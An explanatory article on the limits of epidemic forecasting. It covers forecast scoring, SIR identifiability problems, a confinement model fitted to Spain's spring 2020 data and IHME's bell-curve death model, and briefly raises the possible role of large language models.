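# Why mechanistic and statistical models struggle with short-term pandemic forecasts, and where large language models might help

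## How outbreak forecasts are made and scored

A short-term outbreak forecast predicts how many people will test positive for a disease, enter hospital with it or die of it, usually over the next one to four weeks. Health officials use these forecasts to plan staffing and supplies and to decide on measures such as school closures. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting exercise, FluSight, in nearly every season since 2013–14. Forecasting expanded during the COVID-19 pandemic, when dozens of university, company and government teams published new forecasts every week.

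Those forecasts did worst when the epidemic changed direction or speed, which is also when people most needed them. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases and found that they were least accurate when counts were rising or falling fast. Deaths are easier to predict because reported cases give some warning of them, but *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many once it was falling. *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (CDC, 2026) reports that influenza forecasts also got worse around periods of rapid change.

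### Forecasts, scenario projections and nowcasts

Epidemic modellers use the word "forecast" more narrowly than most people do. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what will happen, accounting for all the uncertainty about policy, behaviour and new variants. A scenario projection describes what would happen under a stated condition, such as half of adults taking a booster, and usually gives no probability that the condition will be met. A nowcast estimates the present, such as this week's true number of admissions, which has to be inferred because the latest surveillance counts are always incomplete.

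Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, point out that evaluators can check forecasts and nowcasts against what later happened, but can rarely do so for scenario projections because their assumptions almost never come true in full. By contrast, in the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London reserves "projection" for a curve that extends the current situation with all conditions held constant, and stresses that people often confuse such curves with forecasts.

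In practice, forecasts and projections overlap. The organisers of the main US COVID-19 exercise asked for unconditional forecasts, but Cramer and colleagues report that most models depended on some assumption, stated or not, about how policy and behaviour would develop. Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a government responds to an alarming forecast by restricting gatherings, the predicted wave may never arrive, and *On the role of data, statistics and decisions in a pandemic* argues that such predictions are therefore closer to projections. A team can get a bad score even if it was right about what would have happened without the restrictions.

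### The SIR model and why its epidemics peak

Mechanistic models simulate how infection passes through a population. The simplest in common use, the SIR model, sorts everyone into three compartments: susceptible, infected and recovered. Write $S$, $I$ and $R$ for the share of the population in each, so that the three always add up to 1. Three equations give the rate at which each share changes over time $t$:

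$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The transmission rate $\beta$ combines how often people meet with how likely a meeting is to pass on the infection. The product $SI$ appears because a new infection requires one susceptible person and one infected person. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the inverse of the average infectious period, so an infection that lasts five days has a $\gamma$ of 0.2 per day. The ratio $\beta/\gamma$ is the basic reproduction number, $R_0$, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible.

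The peak follows from the middle equation. Taking out the common factor gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \gamma I \,(R_0 S - 1)$$

Since $\gamma$ and $I$ are positive, the sign of the bracket decides everything. Infections grow while $R_0 S$ is above 1, shrink while it is below 1, and peak at the moment when $S = 1/R_0$. With an $R_0$ of 2.5 that happens when 40% of the population is still susceptible, which means that 60% have already caught the disease if nobody was immune at the start. (The number of *new* infections per day, $\beta S I$, crests slightly earlier, when $S - I = 1/R_0$. Hospital admissions and deaths crest later than infections because illness takes time to develop.)

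Early on, when $S$ is close to 1, the same equation reduces to exponential growth at the rate $\beta - \gamma$. With an $R_0$ of 2.5 and a five-day infectious period, the rate is 0.3 per day and infections double about every 2.3 days. The early curve contains very little information about where it will bend, so a model fitted before the peak can match the data well and still misplace the peak badly, as happened in Spain in spring 2020.

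The product $R_0 S$ is the SIR model's version of the effective reproduction number, $R_t$, which is the average number of people one case infects given the immunity, behaviour and control measures at the time. An epidemic grows when $R_t$ is above 1, holds steady at 1 and wanes below 1 (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling*), so infections reach a turning point when $R_t$ crosses 1.

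In the textbook SIR model, $\beta$ is constant, so $R_t$ can fall below 1 only when enough people are no longer susceptible. In real epidemics, changes in behaviour or in the virus can also move $R_t$. If $R_0$ is 2.5, 95% of people are still susceptible, and the population cuts its contacts by 65%, $R_t$ falls to about 0.83 and infections decline, even though hardly anyone is immune. A new variant can raise $R_t$ by increasing $\beta$ or by making recovered people susceptible again. A modeller can let $\beta$ vary over time, but someone then has to supply its future values, which depend on how people and governments will act and how the virus will evolve. Only 7 of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

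Modellers have refined the basic scheme in many ways. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, add a latent stage for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. Others drop the assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else by dividing the population into linked regions, placing people in a contact network, or simulating individuals one by one. These refinements describe contact more realistically, but on their own they do not predict when contact will change.

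### Forecasting from past counts

Statistical models predict future counts from patterns in earlier ones, without modeling how the disease spreads. The simplest is persistence, which takes next week's count to be the same as this week's and so never predicts a switch between growth and decline. With a range drawn from past week-to-week changes, it makes a respectable forecast, and forecasting exercises use it as the baseline that other models have to beat.

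Autoregression goes a step further and predicts the next count $y_{t+1}$ as a weighted sum of recent ones:

$$y_{t+1} = a + b_1 y_t + b_2 y_{t-1} + \dots$$

The modeller estimates $a$ and the weights $b$ from past data. An autoregression can continue a rise that is already under way, but for the same reason it is prone to predicting further growth after the peak. Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function. Gradient boosting, for instance, adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the series in order and carries forward a summary of earlier weeks. Machine-learning models can find patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, if past data contain enough examples of them.

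Some successful models fall between the two families. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) lists an autoregressive model, a gradient-boosting model and a renewal-equation model among the better performers in the current US COVID-19 exercise. A renewal equation represents transmission without using compartments. It calculates today's new infections as $R_t$ times a weighted sum of recent infections, with weights that reflect how long people take to infect others.

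The usual advice is to use mechanistic models for long horizons and statistical models for short ones. *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that mechanistic models can include assumptions about vaccines or policy, which matter over months, while statistical models adapt quickly to the latest trend, which matters over weeks. *Infectious disease surveillance needs for the United States* similarly describes forecasts as covering days to weeks and scenario models as covering months to years. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a joint project of several modelling teams, has used horizons of 3 to 24 months. Brouwer and colleagues, who build mechanistic models, say these models excel at comparing scenarios but are "notoriously poor at forecasting" because real conditions soon depart from their assumptions.

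The most accurate forecasters of COVID-19 deaths in Cramer and colleagues' comparison included both models with mechanistic components and mostly statistical ones, so the record does not fully support the advice to choose between the two types by forecast horizon. A model better suited to short horizons may also still be poor at predicting turning points, because even a model that adapts quickly can adjust to a new trend only after it appears in the data.

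### Forecast hubs and ensembles

Forecasting methods can be compared reliably only if teams forecast the same quantity in the same format. Forecast hubs therefore set the target, places, horizons and deadline, collect a file from each team in every round, and later compare the predictions with the outcomes. FluSight was one of the earliest hubs for infectious disease. CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes the forecasts it collected of cases, hospitalisations and deaths at county, state and national level. In the first ten months of 2021, the hub received death forecasts from about 41 models a week.

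Teams submit each forecast as a set of quantiles. A team gives the outcome a 90% chance of falling below its 0.9 quantile, and the 0.5 quantile is the median. Pairs of quantiles form prediction intervals. The 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles bound the central 50% interval, and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles bound the 95% interval. The hub required 23 quantiles for deaths, which make a median and 11 intervals. It required seven for cases, which teams could also forecast for more than 3,000 counties. The COVID-19 hub now asks for 23 quantiles for hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories, for the current week and each of the next three.

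A common format also makes it easy to combine models. The hub's ensemble at first averaged all eligible forecasts at each quantile level. From late July 2020 it took their median instead, which one extreme forecast barely affects. Cramer and colleagues found that the ensemble was the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of the outcomes it predicted. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

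Combining forecasts works best when the models err in different directions, so that their errors partly cancel, but at a turning point they often err in the same direction. If nearly every team forecasts a continued rise, the median forecast also rises. If no team forecasts a downturn, no weighting of their forecasts can produce one.

### Coverage and the weighted interval score

A forecast given as ranges can have its centre in the wrong place, or its ranges can be too narrow or too wide. The ranges are tested by coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. A 95% interval should have a coverage of about 95%. Over 79 weeks of death forecasts, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 53%, which is close to ideal. One individual model's 95% intervals contained only 31%, and most models' intervals were too narrow.

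Coverage cannot serve as the only measure, because a team could reach 95% simply by submitting enormous ranges most of the time. Influenza forecasters used to rely on the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. That requires a full probability distribution, and quantiles do not supply one. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, therefore set out the weighted interval score (WIS), which has become the field's standard. It starts from a score for one interval. Let $y$ be the outcome, and let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper ends of the interval that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$:

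$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y > u)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. So the score is the width of the interval, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty grows with the distance of the miss, and it is steeper for intervals that claimed more certainty: for a 95% interval, $2/\alpha$ is 40, against 4 for a 50% interval. The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median $m$:

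$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + 1/2}\left( \frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k} \right)$$

Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same unit as the data, such as hospital admissions. If a forecast has no intervals, the formula reduces to the absolute error.

Take a forecast with a median of 100 and a single 50% interval from 80 to 120, and suppose that the outcome is 150. Here $K$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The interval is 40 wide and the outcome lies 30 above its upper end, so the interval score is $40 + 4 \times 30 = 160$. The median missed by 50. The WIS is then

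$$\frac{0.5 \times 50 + 0.25 \times 160}{1.5} = \frac{65}{1.5} \approx 43.3$$

Had the outcome been 100, the same forecast would have scored about 6.7. A more cautious team with the same median and an interval from 50 to 150 would have scored 33.3 on the outcome of 150 and 16.7 on the outcome of 100. Its score is 10 points better in the surge week and 10 points worse in the quiet week. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the wide interval would match or beat the narrow one on average only if surges came at least as often as quiet weeks. Surges are less common than quiet weeks, so a model can achieve a good average score with intervals that are far too narrow for a turning point.

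WIS is a proper score, so teams have no incentive to report anything other than their real beliefs. It also gives credit for being nearly right. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for an outcome of 190, one with a mean of 60 and a narrower one with a mean of 80. The logarithmic score favours the first because its upper tail is slightly heavier. WIS, where lower is better, favours the second, at 87.8 against 103.9. If the forecasts are of hospital beds needed, the second seems more useful, since a planner who prepared for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds ready instead of 118. Bracher and colleagues concede that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single badly misguided forecast has very serious consequences, as could well be true of a missed surge.

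WIS is in the units of the data, so it rises with the counts. A score of 40 would be poor for Vermont but excellent for the whole country. Evaluators therefore report relative WIS. For each pair of models, they divide one model's mean WIS by the other's. They then take the geometric mean of each model's ratios and rescale the results so that the baseline equals 1. Comparing models in pairs also limits the advantage of submitting forecasts only in easy weeks. In the study of death forecasts, the ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, or 39% less error than the persistence baseline.

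Comparisons between studies depend heavily on the choice of baseline. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting from wastewater data, uses an autoregressive model as its baseline, so a relative WIS of 0.9 there is not equivalent to 0.9 in FluSight. The score itself has changed little since 2020, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the 11 prediction intervals that the COVID-19 hub adopted for deaths that year.

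### Testing forecasts fairly

An average score, relative or not, doesn't show whether a model did better at the turning points or in the long stretches between them. Scoring only the turning points doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that predicted a doubling every week would score well if evaluators picked out the weeks in which counts doubled. Cramer and colleagues raise this objection to their own analysis of selected waves, and note that it is difficult to adapt proper scores to weigh turning points and other weeks sensibly. Lopez and colleagues took a sounder approach by using estimates of $R_t$ to sort every week in every state into a rising, peak, falling or low phase. They compared models across all four, so that false alarms counted as well as misses.

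The timing of a forecast matters just as much. In a prospective test, teams fix their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Hubs do this routinely, and outsiders can check it in their public, time-stamped files. In a retrospective test, researchers run a model on past weeks and withhold the later data. Aygün and colleagues tested their forecasting programs this way on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season. Retrospective tests take little effort to run and allow controlled comparisons, such as running the same model with and without one source of data. They are also easier to pass, because researchers know how the season went when they choose their methods, and the counts they use may include corrections that forecasters did not have at the time. If the model was trained on text, that text may also have described the wave it is supposed to predict.

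### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, typically a word or part of one. In the process it picks up much of the structure and content of what people have written, and developers can then adapt it to answer questions, sort documents into categories or write programs. Its appeal for forecasting is that it can take text as input. It can use the wording of an order to close restaurants, or a laboratory report that a new variant spreads faster and partly escapes immunity, alongside a description of recent counts. An SIR model can include the order only as a number, someone's guess at how far $\beta$ will fall, and an autoregression can include it only as a column of figures with enough past closures to estimate an effect. Such documents sometimes appear before the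 change they concern has reached the case data, so forecasters could in principle use them to anticipate a turn that no model of past counts can detect. It is much less clear whether an LLM can judge how large the change will be. As Du and colleagues acknowledge, LLMs typically struggle with series of numbers because they break continuous values into fragments of text.

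## Spain, spring 2020: a compartmental model fitted before the peak

Spain closed its schools and universities on 11 March 2020, ordered people to stay at home on 14 March and shut all non-essential businesses for two weeks from 30 March. At the end of the month, active cases were still rising, but more slowly. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded that nobody could have forecast the peak at that point by fitting a mechanistic model to the official counts. Their model matched the past closely, but the same fit was consistent with both an approaching peak and continued exponential growth.

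### An SIR model with confinement

The model adds to the SIR scheme a compartment $C$ for confined people, who are susceptible but cannot catch the disease while they stay at home. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate $q$ per day. Confined people leave it at a rate $p$, either because they do essential work or because they ignore the rules. Castro and colleagues also separated recoveries from deaths, but merged them again for the fit because Spain's separate figures were unreliable. If $\gamma$ is the rate at which infected people recover or die, the main equations are

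$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I - qS + pC, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = qS - pC, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I$$

While few people have been infected, $S$ falls almost entirely because of confinement. The share of people outside confinement falls towards $p/(p+q)$, and the effective reproduction number falls from $R_0$ towards $R_0\,p/(p+q)$. If that final value is below 1, infections peak and decline. If it is above 1, the epidemic settles into slower exponential growth until enough people are immune. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown is not evidence that a peak is coming.

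When there is a peak, it arrives this many days after confinement begins:

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{1}{p+q}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta q}{\gamma(p+q) - \beta p}\right)$$

The denominator inside the logarithm shrinks to zero as the final reproduction number approaches 1, so near that threshold a small change in one rate moves the peak by weeks. The median estimates for Spain were 0.425 per day for $\beta$, 0.021 for $\gamma$ and 0.062 for $q$. With these values, the formula gives a peak on day 62 if 0.2% of confined people leave each day and on day 87 if 0.3% do. At 0.4%, confinement never produces a peak. The median estimate of this daily exit rate, $p$, was 0.7%.

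Taken literally, these rates imply an $R_0$ of about 20. Castro and colleagues caution that rates fitted to such a simple model are "effective" values, which also reflect whatever the model leaves out and may not match direct measurements of the disease.

### A 26% chance of a peak

The pre-peak fit used the health ministry's daily counts for 1 to 29 March as they stood on 1 April, without later revisions. Castro and colleagues used a Bayesian method. They began with broad ranges for the four rates, gave more weight to combinations that reproduced the counts well, and ran the model forward under each combination to produce a range of possible curves rather than a single one.

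Confinement brought the epidemic under control in only 26% of those futures and slowed its growth in the other 74%. The 95% interval ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Active cases actually peaked around 18 April, 20 days after the last data point.

It would be unfair to count this as a plain miss, because the 26% applied to the first lockdown and the government tightened the rules the day after the fitted data ended. Castro and colleagues think the stricter measures may have been important in bringing about the peak. Giving a 26% probability to what then happens also doesn't necessarily make a forecast bad. But this one would have been of little use to a hospital planner, who would have had to prepare for two opposite outcomes.

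Adding data improved the forecasts less than one might expect. Once the fit included the peak itself, the intervals looked narrower, but the counts still drifted away from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. With data up to 9 May, the predicted date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months, centred on the end of October. Nobody could check this prediction, because Spain stopped publishing recoveries on 17 May. The range did not shrink steadily as Castro and colleagues added days of data, and in some stretches the extra days made the forecast no more certain.

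To test whether poor surveillance caused the uncertainty, they generated artificial counts from the model itself, with no noise or missing cases, and fitted the model to the growing phase. The predicted curves still spread widely. They had chosen rates under which confinement would fail, and the fitted model gave confinement a 3% chance of success. This is much more decisive than the 26% from the real counts, which suggests that clean data would help a forecaster judge whether a peak is coming, even if the size of the epidemic remained very uncertain.

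Some other models produced more confident forecasts that spring only because they could not represent a lockdown that slows an epidemic without stopping it. Castro and colleagues point out that logistic and similar growth curves always level off, and that in one published quarantine model any quarantine, however weak, eventually stops the epidemic.

### Two epidemics with the same early curve

Even the basic SIR model, which doesn't include confinement, has this problem. Many pairs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ give the same early growth rate, $\beta - \gamma$, but can lead to very different epidemics.

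The height of the peak depends on their ratio, $R_0$. Dividing the SIR equation for $I$ by the one for $S$ removes time and gives

$$\frac{dI}{dS} = -1 + \frac{1}{R_0 S}$$

Starting from a population in which almost everyone is susceptible, this integrates to $I = 1 - S + \ln(S)/R_0$. Putting in the peak condition, $S = 1/R_0$, gives the share of people infected at the peak:

$$I_{\text{peak}} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

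Compare an infection that lasts five days on average with one that lasts ten:

| | Five-day infection | Ten-day infection |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate $\beta$, per day | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Recovery rate $\gamma$, per day | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Early growth rate, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $R_0$ | 2 | 3 |
| Share infected at once at the peak | 15% | 30% |
| Share infected by the end | 80% | 94% |
| Reproduction number if contacts fall by 55% early on | 0.9 | 1.35 |

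Both epidemics double about every three and a half days. When 1% of the population is infected, the growth rate has fallen to about 0.192 per day for the five-day infection and 0.196 for the ten-day one. Ordinary noise in daily counts would easily hide this difference. But if the same share of infected people is in hospital, the ten-day infection needs about twice as many beds at its peak.

Unreported cases make the two infections even harder to tell apart. For the same number of infected people, the five-day infection causes a third more new infections per day, but the reported counts are the same if testing finds 15% of new five-day infections and 20% of new ten-day ones, since $0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.20 \times 0.3$. In spring 2020 nobody knew the reporting rate, and *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* notes that it also changed with testing policy.

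Statisticians call this a failure of practical identifiability. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, distinguish it from structural identifiability. A model is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would single out one set of parameters, and practically identifiable if realistic data come close to doing so. A structurally identifiable model can still be useless for estimating its parameters, because large changes in them barely alter the observable curve.

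Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, measured how severe the problem can be. They simulated an epidemic with an $R_0$ of 3 in a population of 10 million, added noise to the daily counts, fitted the SIR model and repeated this 1,000 times. The estimates of $R_0$ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran to the peak, when more than half the population had already been infected. Nearly all the estimates of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lay along a line on which $\beta - \gamma$ was constant, so the fits recovered the growth rate well but $\beta$ and $\gamma$ themselves poorly.

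Melikechi and colleagues then fitted the model to New York City's reported cases from the first two weeks of its outbreak. If they assumed that testing found 1% of infections, the best estimate of $R_0$ was 1.03. At 10% it was 1.39, and at 25% it was 3.58. The growth rate stayed close to 0.6 per day in every case. Some of these fits are absurd. The one for 1% reporting implies that people stay infectious for little more than an hour. They acknowledge that a forecaster with outside knowledge of the infectious period could rule such values out. Gallo and colleagues prove more generally that fixing a parameter from medical evidence, or measuring one more of the model's compartments, never worsens practical identifiability.

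Peak timing may be easier to learn than $R_0$. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, tracked how quickly various quantities could be learned from a simulated outbreak. By the peak, the data had made the true values of the growth rate, peak height and peak date more than 20 times as probable as at the start, while $R_0$ and the final size often remained poorly known. Similarly, *What Can We Estimate From Fatality and Infectious Case Data* reports precise estimates of timing from fits that could not determine $R_0$. For China and South Korea, those estimates hardly changed when five more days of data were added, but the wave in both countries was already nearly over.

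These results are consistent with the Spanish one. Case and colleagues assumed a constant transmission rate, so their outbreaks had to peak as people became immune. In Spain, the peak depended on how many people stayed at home, and it was uncertain whether there would be one.

### Small errors and changing contacts

Even if a forecaster knew the infectious period and the reporting rate, small errors in the growth rate would still become large errors in the forecast. If the true rate is 0.20 per day and the estimate is 0.22, the forecast is 15% too high after one week, 32% after two and 75% after four. After eight weeks of unchecked growth, it would be about three times the true value. Castro and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where small differences in today's conditions also grow exponentially, although epidemics are not chaotic in the technical sense. This is a good reason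 to keep horizons short, since the error is tolerable at one week but far too large at two months.

Contact rates that change after the forecast are harder to deal with. Forecasters could not have worked out from the counts up to 29 March, however accurate, how Spaniards would respond to the closures of 30 March. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports ten weeks of forecasts during the second wave, with evaluation rules fixed in advance. It similarly treats noisy and delayed data as an obstacle, but the social and political dynamics of an epidemic as the more fundamental difficulty, which limits prediction to short horizons.

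People also change their behaviour without being told to, taking more care when hospitals fill up and less when the danger seems to have passed. These changes can reverse an epidemic's growth or decline. *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread* (2025) fitted a model that left out these changes to hospital admissions in New York City up to late July 2020. The model reproduced the first wave reasonably well but missed the second.

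One remedy is to include people's response to the epidemic in the model. In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) used an SEIR model, which is an SIR model with a latent stage. They multiplied its transmission rate by $1 - x$, where $x$ is the share of people who keep their distance. That share rises when distancing leaves people better off than ignoring the rules, which depends on how common the infection is. They estimated four numbers describing these incentives from 120 days of hospital data in each of four US states, then forecast infections over the following months.

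In Texas, Arizona and California, the plain seasonal model predicted a rapid decline and missed the resurgence that followed. Adding behaviour to the model cut the error by 34–56% at 60 days and by 31–50% at 90 days, though the California forecasts still misjudged the timing and size of the later peak. In Colorado, where seasonal change alone was enough to produce a second wave, adding behaviour made no clear difference.

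The comparison probably favours the new model somewhat, because the plain one had no equivalent of the four numbers fitted to each state's data. The test was also retrospective and forecast much further ahead than a hub does. Even so, it is one of relatively few direct tests. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with built-in behaviour, which found that 68% of the studies fitted their models to data but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened. Models of this kind account for government orders only through their effect on past infections. Some researchers now hope that LLMs can simulate how people respond to news of such orders.

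### Scenarios and regular refitting

Defenders of mechanistic models can accept most of this. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* argues that early projections, even inaccurate ones, are valuable as warnings of what would happen if nobody took further measures. On this view, a health ministry can still use the models to compare policies, and can correct its short-term forecasts by refitting the models every week or letting the reproduction number vary over time.

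A model is a weaker basis for comparing policies than it looks if its parameters are unknown. In the example above, a 55% cut in contacts ends the five-day epidemic but leaves the ten-day one growing, and the early counts fit both. Case and colleagues also conclude from their simulations that parameter sets that give similar results before an intervention can give different results after it. Comparing policies therefore requires evidence beyond the case counts. For example, a study of how long patients stay infectious would be enough to distinguish the two epidemics in the table.

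The case for refitting is stronger, because a forecast one or two weeks ahead depends mainly on the current growth rate, which can be estimated from the data. *A real-world data validation of the value of early-stage SIR modelling* reports that very early projections of the hospital beds needed in Wuhan were poor but generally improved as cases accumulated.

Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) ran the broadest test in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. They simulated 324 outbreaks with different diseases and patterns of movement, and refitted 14 models every 20 days to forecast the number of people in hospital. One mechanistic model, which used mobility data to vary its transmission rate, had an average error of 21% at seven days and 41% at 14. A baseline that repeated the past week's average had errors of 55% and 100%. Every mechanistic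 model ranked higher at 14 days than at seven, and every autoregression except the baseline ranked lower.

These results support refitting, but they do not show that describing transmission is necessary. A simple exponential curve had average errors of 17% and 39%, slightly lower than the mobility model's, and an autoregression using several data series had the best average rank on WIS. Giving a mechanistic model the true recovery rates barely helped, presumably because a two-week forecast depends little on them. The mobility model was the best when transmission was very low, but seven others beat it when the reproduction number was between 1.2 and 3. The outbreaks also came from a mechanistic simulator, and the individual models did worse on real COVID-19 data.

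Turning points are harder to forecast. Refitting a model cannot reveal a change before it appears in the data, and a time-varying reproduction number helps only if the forecaster can predict its future values. *Epidemic evolution models to the test of Covid-19* predicted them by extrapolating a declining transmission term. Its second forecast was much better than its first, but it was made when the epidemic had just reached its peak.

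Earlier outbreaks suggest how long the delay can be. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* repeatedly fitted a growth curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect its three turning points only 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. Delays of that length take up most or all of a one-week forecast. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

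At least one forecast appears to have succeeded. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes a forecast completed on 10 April 2022 that correctly put the city's turning point on 13 April. The paper was submitted to a preprint server the day before the turn, so the forecast could not have been adjusted afterwards. But three days is a short lead, and the city was already under a strict lockdown. One correct date is also weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail, since researchers have less reason to write a paper about a predicted peak that did not arrive.

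## United States, spring 2020: a curve fitted to deaths

The best-known American model gave every state a peak date, whereas the Spanish model left open whether there would be a peak at all. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, built the American model to help the university's hospitals plan for a surge of patients and released it on 26 March 2020. Three days later Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, cited it at a press briefing. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder, 2021) counts it among the most influential COVID-19 models in the country. The first release predicted a peak of 2,271 deaths on 15 April and a total of 81,114 by August. Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) reported these figures five days after the release.

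### A peak date taken from other places

IHME's forecasting team fitted a curve directly to reported deaths, which depend less on testing than reported cases do, instead of simulating transmission. In *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), which describes the April version, the team objected that compartmental models generally assume random mixing, implied millions of deaths and had rarely forecast a peak followed by a decline.

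The technical appendix, *CurveFit Tool and Analyses* (2020), gives the curve. Daily deaths per head of population, $m$, follow

$$m(t) = \frac{p\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\pi}}\; e^{-\alpha^2 (t-\beta)^2}$$

where $t$ counts the days since a place's cumulative deaths passed 0.31 per million. The final toll per head is $p$, the steepness of the curve is $\alpha$ and the date of the peak is $\beta$. This is the bell curve of the normal distribution. It is symmetric, so the decline mirrors the rise and as many people die after the peak as before it.

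Before the peak, a place's own deaths contain little information about $\beta$, for the same reasons as in Spain. IHME therefore estimated it from places that had already peaked. At first Wuhan was the only one. By mid-April there were 13: Wuhan, ten regions of Italy and Spain, and two counties in Washington State. IHME related the date of each peak to how soon the authorities had closed schools and businesses and restricted movement, then applied the same relationship elsewhere. It assumed that existing measures would stay in force and that any state without the full set would adopt the rest within a week (three weeks in forecasts from 17 April). This gave every state a real or assumed closure date from which the model could calculate a peak.

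For places with few data, IHME blended two fits. One followed local deaths closely, while the other relied more on places where deaths had already peaked and was given more weight further into the forecast. The forecast for the next few days was therefore based mostly on local data, while the predicted decline was based largely on data from Wuhan and, later, Italy and Spain. In the appendix, IHME defended the fixed shape by arguing that rigid assumptions make forecasts more stable.

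### What the bell shape assumes

The growth rate of daily deaths under this curve is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln m(t) = 2\alpha^2(\beta - t)$$

The growth rate of daily deaths on the fitted curve falls by the same amount every day, reaches zero at $\beta$ and keeps falling. Any slowdown in growth therefore implies a peak, unlike in the Spanish model.

Suppose a state has 100 deaths a day, growing at a rate of 0.20 per day, and this rate has been dropping by 0.01 each day. A bell curve fitted to these deaths predicts a peak of about 740 deaths a day in 20 days, and a return to 100 a day 20 days after that. If the growth rate instead stops falling when it reaches zero, deaths stay at about 740 a day, and on day 40 they are more than seven times the forecast. Today's data fit both outcomes equally well. The forecaster assumed a peak and a rapid decline by choosing a bell curve, and fitting the curve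 only put a date on that assumption.

The curve's decline is its least plausible part. In an SIR model, infections cannot shrink faster than the recovery rate $\gamma$, even if transmission stops. The bell curve's proportional rate of decline keeps increasing without limit. If distancing holds the effective reproduction number just below 1, the real decline will be slow. A Johns Hopkins review of the first version, *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, warned that the approach was poorly suited to slow decreases and resurgences.

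In *Caution Warranted*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) compared the method to Farr's law, an old rule that epidemics follow a normal curve, so forecasters need only shift and scale it to fit the data. They also doubted that the places used to set the peak represented the United States well. China had imposed stricter measures than other countries after only 17 deaths, and the model assumed that social distancing would have the same effect everywhere. The places that peaked first were also likely to be those that had controlled the virus best.

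On 17 April, IHME replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 bell curves for places with at least 18 days of data. Their peaks lay two days apart. The sum could have a flat top or a lopsided decline, which matched places such as New York and Liguria better. But the last curve peaked only 12 days after the originally estimated peak, and all 13 fell from then on, so the model still could not produce a second wave. The team listed resurgence as a subject for future work.

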